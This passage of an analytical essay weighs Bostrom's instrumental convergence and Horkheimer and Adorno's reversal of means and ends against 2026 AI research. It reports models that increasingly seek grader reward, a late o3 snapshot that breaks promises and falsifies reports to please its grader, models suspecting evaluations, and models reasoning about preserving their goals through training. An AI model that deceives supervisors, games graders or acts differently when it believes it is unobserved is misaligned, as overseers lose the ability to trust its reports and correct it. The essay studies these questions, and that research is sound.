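AI companies are in that position with respect to each other. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a general slowdown possible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the competing companies, agreed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. By then both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training and releases, but neither was stopping altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

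On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress on safety by January. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get ahead, the benefits are great, and he believed people can build AI safely. He wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

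Anthropic's slowdown does not fit a strict version of Weber's iron cage, because the company chose it. The slowdown came eleven days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and the share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading cannot show that investors approved of the delay, but they clearly did not punish the company for it.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. By that measure, a company can wait about as long as its lead lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

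Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model and found that this wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

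Amodei has reasons besides competition to keep developing AI. He expects it to cure diseases and thinks it can be safe, and a person who believed both might go ahead even without rivals. His promise to stop if he changed his mind would be a good test of how free the company is, but nobody can run that test while he holds his current beliefs.

The employees' statement is more telling, and it fits Weber better than Horkheimer. Its signers still judge ends. They have considered where their work is going, concluded that the world may need more time, and asked for outside help because they expect a company that slows down alone to fall behind. Better reasoning about ends would not free them from that pressure unless their competitors were willing to slow down too.

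## Does pursuing a goal preserve it or wear it away?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worked under strong competitive pressure and could still ask where their work was leading. Horkheimer and Adorno expected such pressure to wear away that ability, until people pursued money or power without knowing what they had wanted it for. Bostrom's thesis, by contrast, implies that an artificial agent that reasons well about means should notice that its final goal needs protecting, and protect it.

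### Why an agent would guard its goal

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some if he took it. That is reason enough to refuse, even if he doesn't admire his pacifism or care about staying the same person.

The argument about machines has the same form. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day and has two days left to run. On the first morning, it can reprogram itself to want cakes instead on the second day. If it keeps its goal, it will make 20 paperclips, and if it switches, it will make 10. It keeps the goal only because it wants paperclips, including those it could make on the second day.

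This depends on how the machine evaluates the second day. If V₁ is its utility function on the first day and V₂ its utility function on the second, the machine just described maximises V₁(day 1) + V₁(day 2). Another machine might maximise V₁(day 1) + V₂(day 2), judging each day by the goal it will have by then. That machine would do best to give itself a very easy goal, such as the sun rising. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that such agents will rewrite their own utility functions if they can, whereas agents that judge the future by their present utility function have no incentive to do so. A machine that considered only the first day would be indifferent to changing its goal, since it makes ten paperclips that day whatever it decides.

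Bostrom argued that agents tend to preserve their goals, assuming that they judge the future by the goals they have now. Even for such agents, he allowed exceptions. If others can inspect an agent's goals, the agent may do better to adopt a goal they trust, as a merchant might sincerely convert to the religion of the town where he trades. When Gallow drew an agent's desires at random, he found only a modest bias towards keeping them.

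### The timing problem

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that an agent that drops its goal is irrational. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for reasons). Bostrom's argument can use only means-rationality, because it is supposed to cover agents with almost any final goal, including agents that never ask whether their goal is good.

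In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will wake up on the second without this goal. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half finished.

It is hard to say when Marian went wrong. On the first day she had the goal and was working on it. On the second day she did nothing about the wall, but by then she no longer wanted it blue, and nobody has to take the means to an end she doesn't have. So there seems to be no time when she had a goal and failed to take a means it required.

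Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate the objection that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. Similarly, a man who means to sail tomorrow and burns his boat today is irrational today, although he won't miss the boat until the morning. They reply that he will have a goal tomorrow that he can't reach, whereas Marian won't. They hold that means-rationality forbids people to deprive themselves of the means to a goal they will still have, but doesn't forbid them to give up the goal itself.

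Critics answer that this misunderstands means-irrationality. People are irrational in this sense when they have an end, see that it requires some step, and don't take the step. Failing to reach a goal isn't enough, since plenty of well-laid plans fail. When Marian turns away from the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be without the button. Because she is choosing today, what she will want tomorrow is irrelevant.

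The critics are right about Marian as described. But a slightly different woman might stop wanting a blue wall at the moment she turns away from the button. Her attitudes never conflict, and she violates no requirement of means-rationality, just as the man with toothache violated none when he gave up the plan to save his teeth. It is hard to say why she would do this, though, because her wish for a blue wall gives her no reason to drop that wish. An agent that acts only on reasons its goal supplies will therefore not drop the goal deliberately, except in the unusual cases where dropping the goal would help achieve it. It could still lose the goal by accident or through someone else's interference.

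The paper's conclusion does look natural for some goals. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. One critic proposed restating her goal as minimizing the number of times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it. By that standard Tuesday is a failure, so she should have kept the goal on Monday. Southan replied that Tuesday is a failure by *the* goal but not by *her* goal, because she no longer has it. Most people would side with Ronya, since few of us would take a pill to make sure we still want cake tomorrow. Derek Parfit described such desires as conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want the thing only on the assumption that we will go on wanting it. Gandhi's concern for other people's lives is different, because he wants them to live whether or not he will care about it later.

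The disagreement is mostly about which kind of goal an artificial agent would have. For an expected-utility maximiser whose utility depends on the colour of the wall, pressing the button has the higher expected utility on the first day, and no question of timing arises. If its utility depends on whether it satisfies whatever goals it has at the time, pressing the button adds no expected utility. Some critics think that a goal hardly counts as one if it doesn't guide an agent's choices about its own future. An employee who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but would happily let the goal lapse overnight, has told her very little. Southan prefers to define a goal broadly, as any end that an agent intends to bring about, because nobody knows what a superintelligent machine would be like and the convergence thesis is meant to cover all such machines.

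That last point is fair, and it limits the thesis. Southan grants that an AI system might well protect its goals if it cared about them as Gandhi cares about killing, and that people may build such systems. But this is a prediction about machines that resemble us in one respect, and it doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone. An agent that wants the world to be a certain way, regardless of what it may want later, still has reason to prevent any change of goal that it can foresee. This claim is narrower than Bostrom's, but still worth worrying about.

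Horkheimer and Adorno were describing changes that people do not foresee. The man who came to work seventy hours a week would have refused the first two extra hours if he had known where they would lead. His case doesn't contradict Bostrom, because people can't guard against changes they don't notice. The predictions conflict only for agents clever enough to foresee such a change, or agents whose goals can change through something other than their own reasoning.

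### Land and the overgrown means

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks agents have no final goals worth guarding. On his blog *Xenosystems*, he argued that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. People's liking for sweet things, for example, spread because sugar gave our ancestors energy, but we now enjoy sweetness so much for its own sake that we buy sweet drinks with no sugar in them. Land concludes that the only real final values are the drives on Omohundro's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He considers intelligence's drive to improve itself the greatest of these, and thinks any mind that serves an outside purpose will lose to one that doesn't.

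This looks like the reversal that Horkheimer and Adorno lamented, except that Land welcomes it. But the sugar example supports a weaker conclusion than Land's, because it explains where a liking came from, not what the liking is for. People who drink diet cola aren't pursuing energy, and evolution has also produced people who use contraception. If means can become ends as varied as sweetness, chess and the love of one's children, the history of values fits the orthogonality thesis quite well.

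Land also doesn't explain why a clever machine would abandon its goal after learning where that goal came from. A machine that wants paperclips will improve its own intelligence as long as this leads to more paperclips. It would need a reason to stop caring about paperclips, and neither the goal nor its history provides one. Land calls it parochial to expect the machine to keep a silly goal, but that is not an argument that the machine would give it up.

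His remark about competition is stronger. Suppose two companies each earn 10 per cent a year on what they own. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its earnings on the orphanage its founder cared about, so it grows by 9 per cent. After a century the first is about two and a half times as large as the second. If survival depends on size, companies with orphanages will disappear, although nobody decided that growth was better than looking after orphans.

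A patient founder could escape this by reinvesting everything for a century and then building the orphanage. An equally patient agent would be as fit as Land's self-improving mind until it began spending resources on its purpose. But it would have to keep that purpose intact for a hundred years without acting on it, and Horkheimer and Adorno would expect the purpose to erode in that time. A government, or a single machine without rivals, could also restrain the competition or end it. Land assumes that nobody can ever restrain selection, but he doesn't establish this.

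### Three ways to change a goal

Goals can change through processes with different causes. One is deliberation, in which an agent has a goal and chooses what to do about it, including whether to change it. Bostrom's argument and the timing problem are both about deliberation.

Training changes a model from the outside. Developers score the model's responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more common. The model's existing goals, if it has any, influence this process only if they affect how it responds. Land's companies change in a similar way, with market results in place of developers' scores.

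In habituation, a person or an institution adopts a means to something they want and gradually comes to care about the means. Horkheimer and Adorno described this process, and added that people suppress the desires that would have led them to stop. Habituation need not end badly. In the United States, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis paid for much of the work that led to the polio vaccine of 1955. Once its purpose was largely achieved, the foundation kept its organisation, with thousands of volunteers and a talent for raising money, and turned to birth defects. By contrast, a paperclip machine that had made every possible paperclip would have no reason to continue.

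An argument about deliberation can't show what training will do. Even if every rational agent preserved its goals perfectly, those goals would be whatever training had left it with. We have some evidence about what training does to goals.

### Keys and chests

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment that seems at first to be a small model of the reversal. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train an agent in a maze containing keys and locked chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so an agent that grabbed every key it saw did well.

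The researchers then put the agent in mazes with more keys than chests. It kept gathering keys, including many it could never use. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where the coin had always been. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

The agent behaved like a miser, but it had never learned what the keys were for, so it can't have forgotten. During training, wanting to open chests and wanting to collect keys led to nearly the same behaviour and reward, so training did little to distinguish between them. The agent's behaviour in the new mazes showed which one it had learned. These agents were small neural networks playing simple games, and unlike today's language models, they could not have represented the fact that somebody was scoring them.

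### What the grader wants

Developers try to get a model to write good code by using scores from a grader, an automated program that evaluates the model's work. The model might learn to aim for a high score instead of good code. As long as the grader rewards only what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which goal it has.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour follows. The researchers wrote thousands of false documents, such as memos, news stories and training manuals, and trained copies of the model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If both copies write in whichever style they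 think the grader likes, the model is seeking reward. The documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences because a helpful model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think they trained that version less thoroughly, and that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

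Next they examined four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership, and with an invented European law about coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. This rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The snapshots' behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other parties.

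Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
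| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about its grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

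The late snapshot's honesty had come to depend on the grader. It kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that honesty was rewarded, so it was not simply dishonest. Nor was the early snapshot reliably honest to begin with, since it broke its promise more often before seeing any of the documents than after seeing either set.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This doesn't undermine the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, and that the amount of training, its variety or the model's ability also matters.

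### Why training might favour the score

The arithmetic behind such a change is simple. Suppose that a model reasons about its grader in a tenth of its attempts, that these attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, and that its other attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time. Imagine that training keeps the successful attempts and makes the model imitate them in proportion. If p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, and a and b are the success rates with and without it, the share changes by

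p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With these numbers, the increase is 0.036 / 0.44, or about 8 percentage points, so the share rises from 10 per cent to 18. Further rounds raise it to 31, 47 and 64 per cent. Real training changes the share in smaller steps, but in the same direction. This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success.

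For a trait to spread, the formula requires only that it correlate with reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a simple artificial policy on rewards that depended only on the hidden quality of its actions, and gave the actions a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality. If none of the actions had the trait, it could not spread, as the formula also implies when p is zero. A habit of thinking about graders could therefore spread without being useful, if it tended to accompany something that was.

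The post *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of when reasoning about reward would beat ordinary skill. In the model, every attempt at a task uses one or the other, and either could in principle become perfect. On a single task, reasoning about reward wins if it starts far enough ahead or improves faster. With many different tasks, it has another advantage, because practice on one task strengthens it on the others. For example, asking what the grader will check for is useful both in sorting lists and in writing a legal summary, while a trick for sorting lists doesn't help with the summary. Enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if the AI hardly ever does it at the start.

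Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers a common way to test them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several models and training pipelines.

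The toy model's prediction about variety needs more testing than its arithmetic does. The toy model ignores any extra computation needed to reason about reward, and it assumes that learning a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. In practice, a model that seeks reward from a coding grader still has to write code that works. If reward-seeking adds only an extra step of reasoning about the grader, training might remove it. Being useful for many tasks also doesn't by itself make an ability dangerous, since addition is useful for many tasks too.

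Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about means that an agent would choose. These studies add a process that neither emphasised, in which training a system on many different tasks strengthens whatever is useful for most of them, even if the system never chooses it. *Physics of RL* mentions power-seeking as another pattern that could spread this way. Means that are useful for many goals could then become more deeply rooted in the system than any of the goals, which is roughly what Land claimed about nature.

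### Is this the reversal of means and ends?

Something like the reversal has happened to the developers. They used the score to get honest, working software, and they have a model that will break a promise for the sake of the score. But they haven't come to value the score for itself. They regard the result as a failure and publish papers about how to detect it.

It is less clear that anything has been reversed in the model. Two university students might both care only about marks. The first arrived curious, learned to ignore every question that wouldn't be in the exam, and after three years had no such questions left. The second never cared about the subject and got in because she was good at exams. Their essays may be indistinguishable, but only the first student has lost anything, and Horkheimer and Adorno's argument is about him. If the university admits people by marks alone, it will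 fill up with students like the second, without anyone having to give up an interest.

Training lies somewhere between these cases. It selects among responses, as the university selects among applicants, but all the responses come from one model, and the selection changes that model. Training also has a counterpart to renunciation. The late snapshot considered telling its supervisor honestly that it couldn't finish the job, but predicted that the grader would mark this as a failure. If graders often do so, training will gradually remove the tendency to stop and admit defeat. The man with the seventy-hour week suppressed his own wish to go home, whereas the model's tendency is suppressed from outside. In this respect the model is closer to the rowers on Odysseus's ship, whose ears he filled with wax, than to Odysseus himself.

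It also matters whether a system can represent what it has supposedly made its end. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which is getting a high reward by means that the designers didn't intend. A well-known agent in a boat-racing game earned more points by going round in circles than by finishing the race. It was hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A language model can seek reward without hacking it. It may see that it could cheat, but write honest code only because it suspects that a grader would catch it. The language model is closer to a case of means replacing ends, even though the boat looks more like one from the outside.

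Even then, the model may not value the score for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can also seek reward to protect something else. A model with some unrelated goal might please its graders so that they don't retrain it, which would be exactly the goal preservation Bostrom predicted. The team's measurements can't distinguish such a model from one that cares only about the score, so the figures of 87 and 9 per cent are compatible with both predictions.

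Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the simpler possibility, that a model comes to want reward for its own sake. Wanting reward in this way requires no unnecessary reasoning about means, while a model that pleases its graders for the sake of another goal has to remember that goal and work out each time that pleasing them serves it. This argument concerns what training is likely to find first, and it would count for less in models that reason easily and at length.

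One model also shows early signs of reasoning that could protect a goal. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally remarks, without prompting, that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considers what kind of agent it wants to be and acts accordingly. The goals it seemed to be protecting were ones its developers would approve of, and nobody has shown that its reasoning protected them. Still, an agent that reasons this way is deliberating about its own training as well as being shaped by it, so Bostrom's argument begins to apply to it.

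### What would tell the predictions apart?

The simplest test is to make a means useless and see whether the agent still wants it. Someone who saves for her old age starts spending when she reaches it, while a miser keeps saving. Researchers could give an agent a clear final goal and a long task in which gathering resources helps, and tell it when the task will end. If Bostrom is right, the agent should use all its resources for the final goal before the deadline. If the goal has worn away, it should keep accumulating resources until time runs out.

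The key-collecting agent would fail this test, but only because of its training. To find the process Horkheimer and Adorno described, the researchers would have to stop training before the task began and check that the agent could pass the test. They would then let it work for weeks, keeping its own notes and plans, and test it again at intervals. A steady decline in its willingness to use up its resources would support Horkheimer and Adorno, especially if the decline was fastest in the agents that controlled themselves most strictly. If an agent noticed the drift in its notes and corrected it, that would support Bostrom.

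To find out why a model seeks reward, we can look at what it does when it is convinced that no grader is present and that nothing it does will affect its training. A model that had pleased its graders to protect another goal could then stop pretending and pursue that goal, which should be the same each time. A model that wanted only the score would have no definite aim, so it might guess what an imaginary grader would like, or behave inconsistently.

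It is hard to convince a model that the conflict between grader and user is real. In some transcripts that Højmark and colleagues collected, models recognised the conflict as a test. One sided with the user because it thought the graders would reward that.

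## Are AI systems goal-directed in the way both arguments assume?

Asking whether a model wants good code or a high score assumes that it wants something. Bostrom's thesis requires an agent whose final goal lasts long enough to be worth planning for. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that people lose their own ends, which assumes they had some to begin with. A language model may have no such ends, and may be more like the employee in *The End of Reason* who lives from one order to the next. Omohundro and many later writers expected otherwise, arguing that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as though it had one consistent set of goals.

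### Paying to go in circles

Suppose a company lets a program choose its office. The program compares two offices at a time on rent, size and location, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Office A has the lowest rent, followed by B and then C. B is the largest, followed by C and A. C has the best location, followed by A and B. The program therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

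The company is in office A when an agent offers to move it to C for £100. The program prefers C, so it accepts. It then pays £100 to move from C to B, and another £100 to move from B to A. The company is back in office A with £300 less, and the program will accept the first offer again.

Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book about whether such cases support expected utility theory, requires that the agents being exploited know in advance which choices they will face. The office program considers only the next offer, and a program that took all three into account might turn down the first. To show that the preferences themselves are at fault, a philosopher needs a series of offers that exploits even a program that takes all of them into account from the start.

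The coherence argument applies this idea to machines:

1. If an agent's preferences break any axiom of the utility theorem, someone can offer it choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not let this happen.
3. So its preferences satisfy the axioms.
4. By the theorem, it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

Writers on AI risk usually add that such an agent will probably gather resources and resist changes to its goals. Yudkowsky (2019) gives a cautious version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argues that a very intelligent machine might still make circular choices where avoiding them takes too much computation. People would not be clever enough to notice, so they may do best to treat it "as if it has some coherent preference ordering".

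### An egg and a wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that nobody has proved the first step. The utility theorem applies only to agents who satisfy its axioms. The claim that other agents will lose out depends on money-pump arguments, which make further assumptions.

Thornley concentrates on completeness, the axiom that an agent given two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can have a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer that option. But the dollar doesn't change her mind, so she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

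A trader might try to exploit her. She swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, which she likes no less, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar. But her preferences don't force her to make the second swap, and she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she will then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent with transitive preferences who can foresee the offers can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference, and that nobody can pump money out of an agent who follows it. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

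Gaps of this kind could make a machine safer. Suppose an agent has a gap between making 100 paperclips before someone switches it off at noon and making 150 before someone switches it off at one o'clock. Because it doesn't prefer the later shutdown, it has no reason to use resources to bring it about. But it may still prefer making 101 paperclips by noon to making 100, and so want more steel. An agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser can therefore still have some of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

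### Who works the pump?

The second step of the coherence argument is also doubtful. An agent with circular preferences loses money only if it meets someone who knows about them, has the right things to offer and wants to take advantage. If a board has three directors, one of whom cares about rent, one about size and one about location, majority voting will give it the same circular preferences as the office program. Many real boards vote by majority, and this doesn't seem to ruin their companies. People who want to cheat a company usually lie to it or know something that it doesn't, and consistent preferences don't protect against either.

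Removing the circle would require the program to give up one of its three preferences, which is a loss by its present standards, and the effort might be better spent learning about the property market. It could instead keep all three and refuse to move more than once a year, which would limit its losses to £100 a year.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published a reply to sceptics defending the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directedness. That seems right, because an agent that notices it has paid for nothing has a reason to change something. But the change can be as small as the program's limit on moves, so the existence of this force doesn't tell us how goal-directed the agent will become.

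Even if all four steps were sound, we could predict very little from the conclusion. Broome's Maurice escaped the charge of circularity by describing his outcomes in more detail. We could do the same for the office program by supposing that it values each of its three moves at more than £100, in which case it has lost nothing. The case for convergence is strongest for goals about results, such as the number of paperclips in the world, and no money pump shows that an agent will have such goals.

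### The mouse and the cheese

If the argument from consistency can't show that machines will have goals, researchers have to examine particular systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses two ways of doing this. On a behavioural definition, a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. On a mechanistic definition, a goal is something inside the system that helps produce its behaviour.

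The standard example for the behavioural definition is a mouse in a maze. If it turns towards the cheese at every fork, it probably wants cheese, and if it turns at random, it probably doesn't. But in a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for it may look just like one wandering about. If every path leads into a black hole, every move is equally good for falling in, so any behaviour fits the hypothesis that the mouse wants to fall in. A mouse may also want cheese but be bad at mazes. Everitt and colleagues try to allow for this by first measuring what a system can do, then asking how much of that ability it uses on the task.

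A harder problem is how precisely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or only a full stomach. Researchers can put other food in the maze to distinguish these possibilities, but each experiment leaves others open. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and a move away from the cheese could be a bluff. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation soon becomes too large to do.

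Looking inside the system avoids some of this, but two systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a detector that works on one can fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse that has learned only to look for something yellow is looking for cheese because the yellow thing people put in its maze is cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it did no better than chance.

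They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but their experiment shows only that goals can be hard to read from weights. Activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, may be more informative. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of a language model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved across a grid to a goal square. From the activations they recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. A step that looks pointless on the real grid may therefore make sense on the model's map, which nobody could tell from its moves alone.

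The model also sometimes collected a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong steps went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The model collected the useless key in 67 per cent of runs.

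Langosco's agent collected spare keys because it had been trained in mazes where keys were scarce. Arghal and colleagues hadn't trained their model in these grids, so it may have picked up its attraction to keys from texts in which they are usually worth having. The model pursued the goal well but was sometimes distracted by keys, which usually help with such goals. The goal itself came from the researchers' instructions, so the map in the model's activations does not show that it had any goal of its own.

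### Maximisers, imitators and hot messes

Many people doubt that language models have lasting goals. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that these models learned by imitating human text, so their goals are roughly human and they don't seem to maximise anything. For example, a chatbot that has fetched some paperclips does not keep recounting them forever. The article also warns that developers had begun to train models by rewarding correct answers, much as they had trained the board-game program AlphaZero, and that this could bring back stranger goals. The snapshots of o3 that increasingly sided with their grader suggest that the warning was justified. A human-like system is not necessarily safe either, since people fight over scarce resources.

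In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into squared bias, which measures how far its average result is from the target, and variance, which measures how much its results scatter around that average.

Suppose a robot is meant to stop on a line. If it always stops 3 centimetres past the line, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0, and we might suspect that it is aiming at a different line. A second robot stops 3 centimetres short half the time and 3 centimetres past the other half, so its squared bias is 0 and its variance is 9. Its average squared error is the same, but it doesn't seem to be aiming at anything else. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which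 is 0 per cent for the first robot and 100 per cent for the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 and found that the models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even when comparing a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In one family of models, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a bad goal.

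Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise even when a larger model is both less biased and less erratic. If a small model has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 10, and a larger one has 1 and 4, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

Incoherence can also depend on what a model believes about its situation. We can apply the same measure to the o3 snapshots that promised not to use an editing tool by treating all the runs as attempts at one task and scoring a broken promise as 1 and a kept one as 0. If a snapshot breaks its promise in a fraction p of runs, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so the incoherent share of the error is 1 − p. When the grader rewarded finishing the job, p rose from 0.40 early in training to 0.87 late, and incoherence fell from 60 to 13 per cent. When the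 grader rewarded honesty, p was only 0.09 for the late snapshot, so its incoherence was 91 per cent, and someone who saw only those runs would have taken its broken promises for accidents.

### Longer tasks

Erratic behaviour limits how much an agent can do, but models' capabilities are growing rapidly. METR, which tests AI systems, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon for public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, a one-hour horizon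 would mean a 50 per cent chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, while a 27-hour horizon would mean a chance of about 2.5 per cent.

A model that works steadily through three days' worth of programming is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and it has an instrumental reason to keep running until it finishes. But its user chose the goal, and the goal ends with the job. An agent asked to make 500 paperclips has no use for more steel once it has made them. The long tasks show that models can keep pursuing a goal, but not that they have one that carries over from one job to the next.

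This difference matters less if a company tells an agent to make as much money as it can for as long as it runs. Reward-seeking could also carry over from one job to the next without anyone asking for it.

### What a suspicious model reveals

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and models often suspect they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as it should.

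This is a serious problem for behavioural definitions. Suppose that one model is always honest and another is honest only when it suspects a test. If both suspect a test in 96 per cent of runs, their behaviour can differ in at most 4 runs in 100, and the researchers may not know which 4. A model that suspects a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, but its behaviour during that test tells us little about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

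Researchers can often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may show why it behaved well, but this too is getting harder to rely on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that help people catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

### Is "the model's utility function" a useful fiction?

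Researchers sometimes talk about a model's utility function as though it were a component of the model. Adorno would have called this identity thinking, because it mistakes a concept for the thing it covers. Rajcic and Søgaard, who don't mention Adorno, similarly warn against reifying goals, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a certain description fits a system. Several descriptions may fit it equally well.

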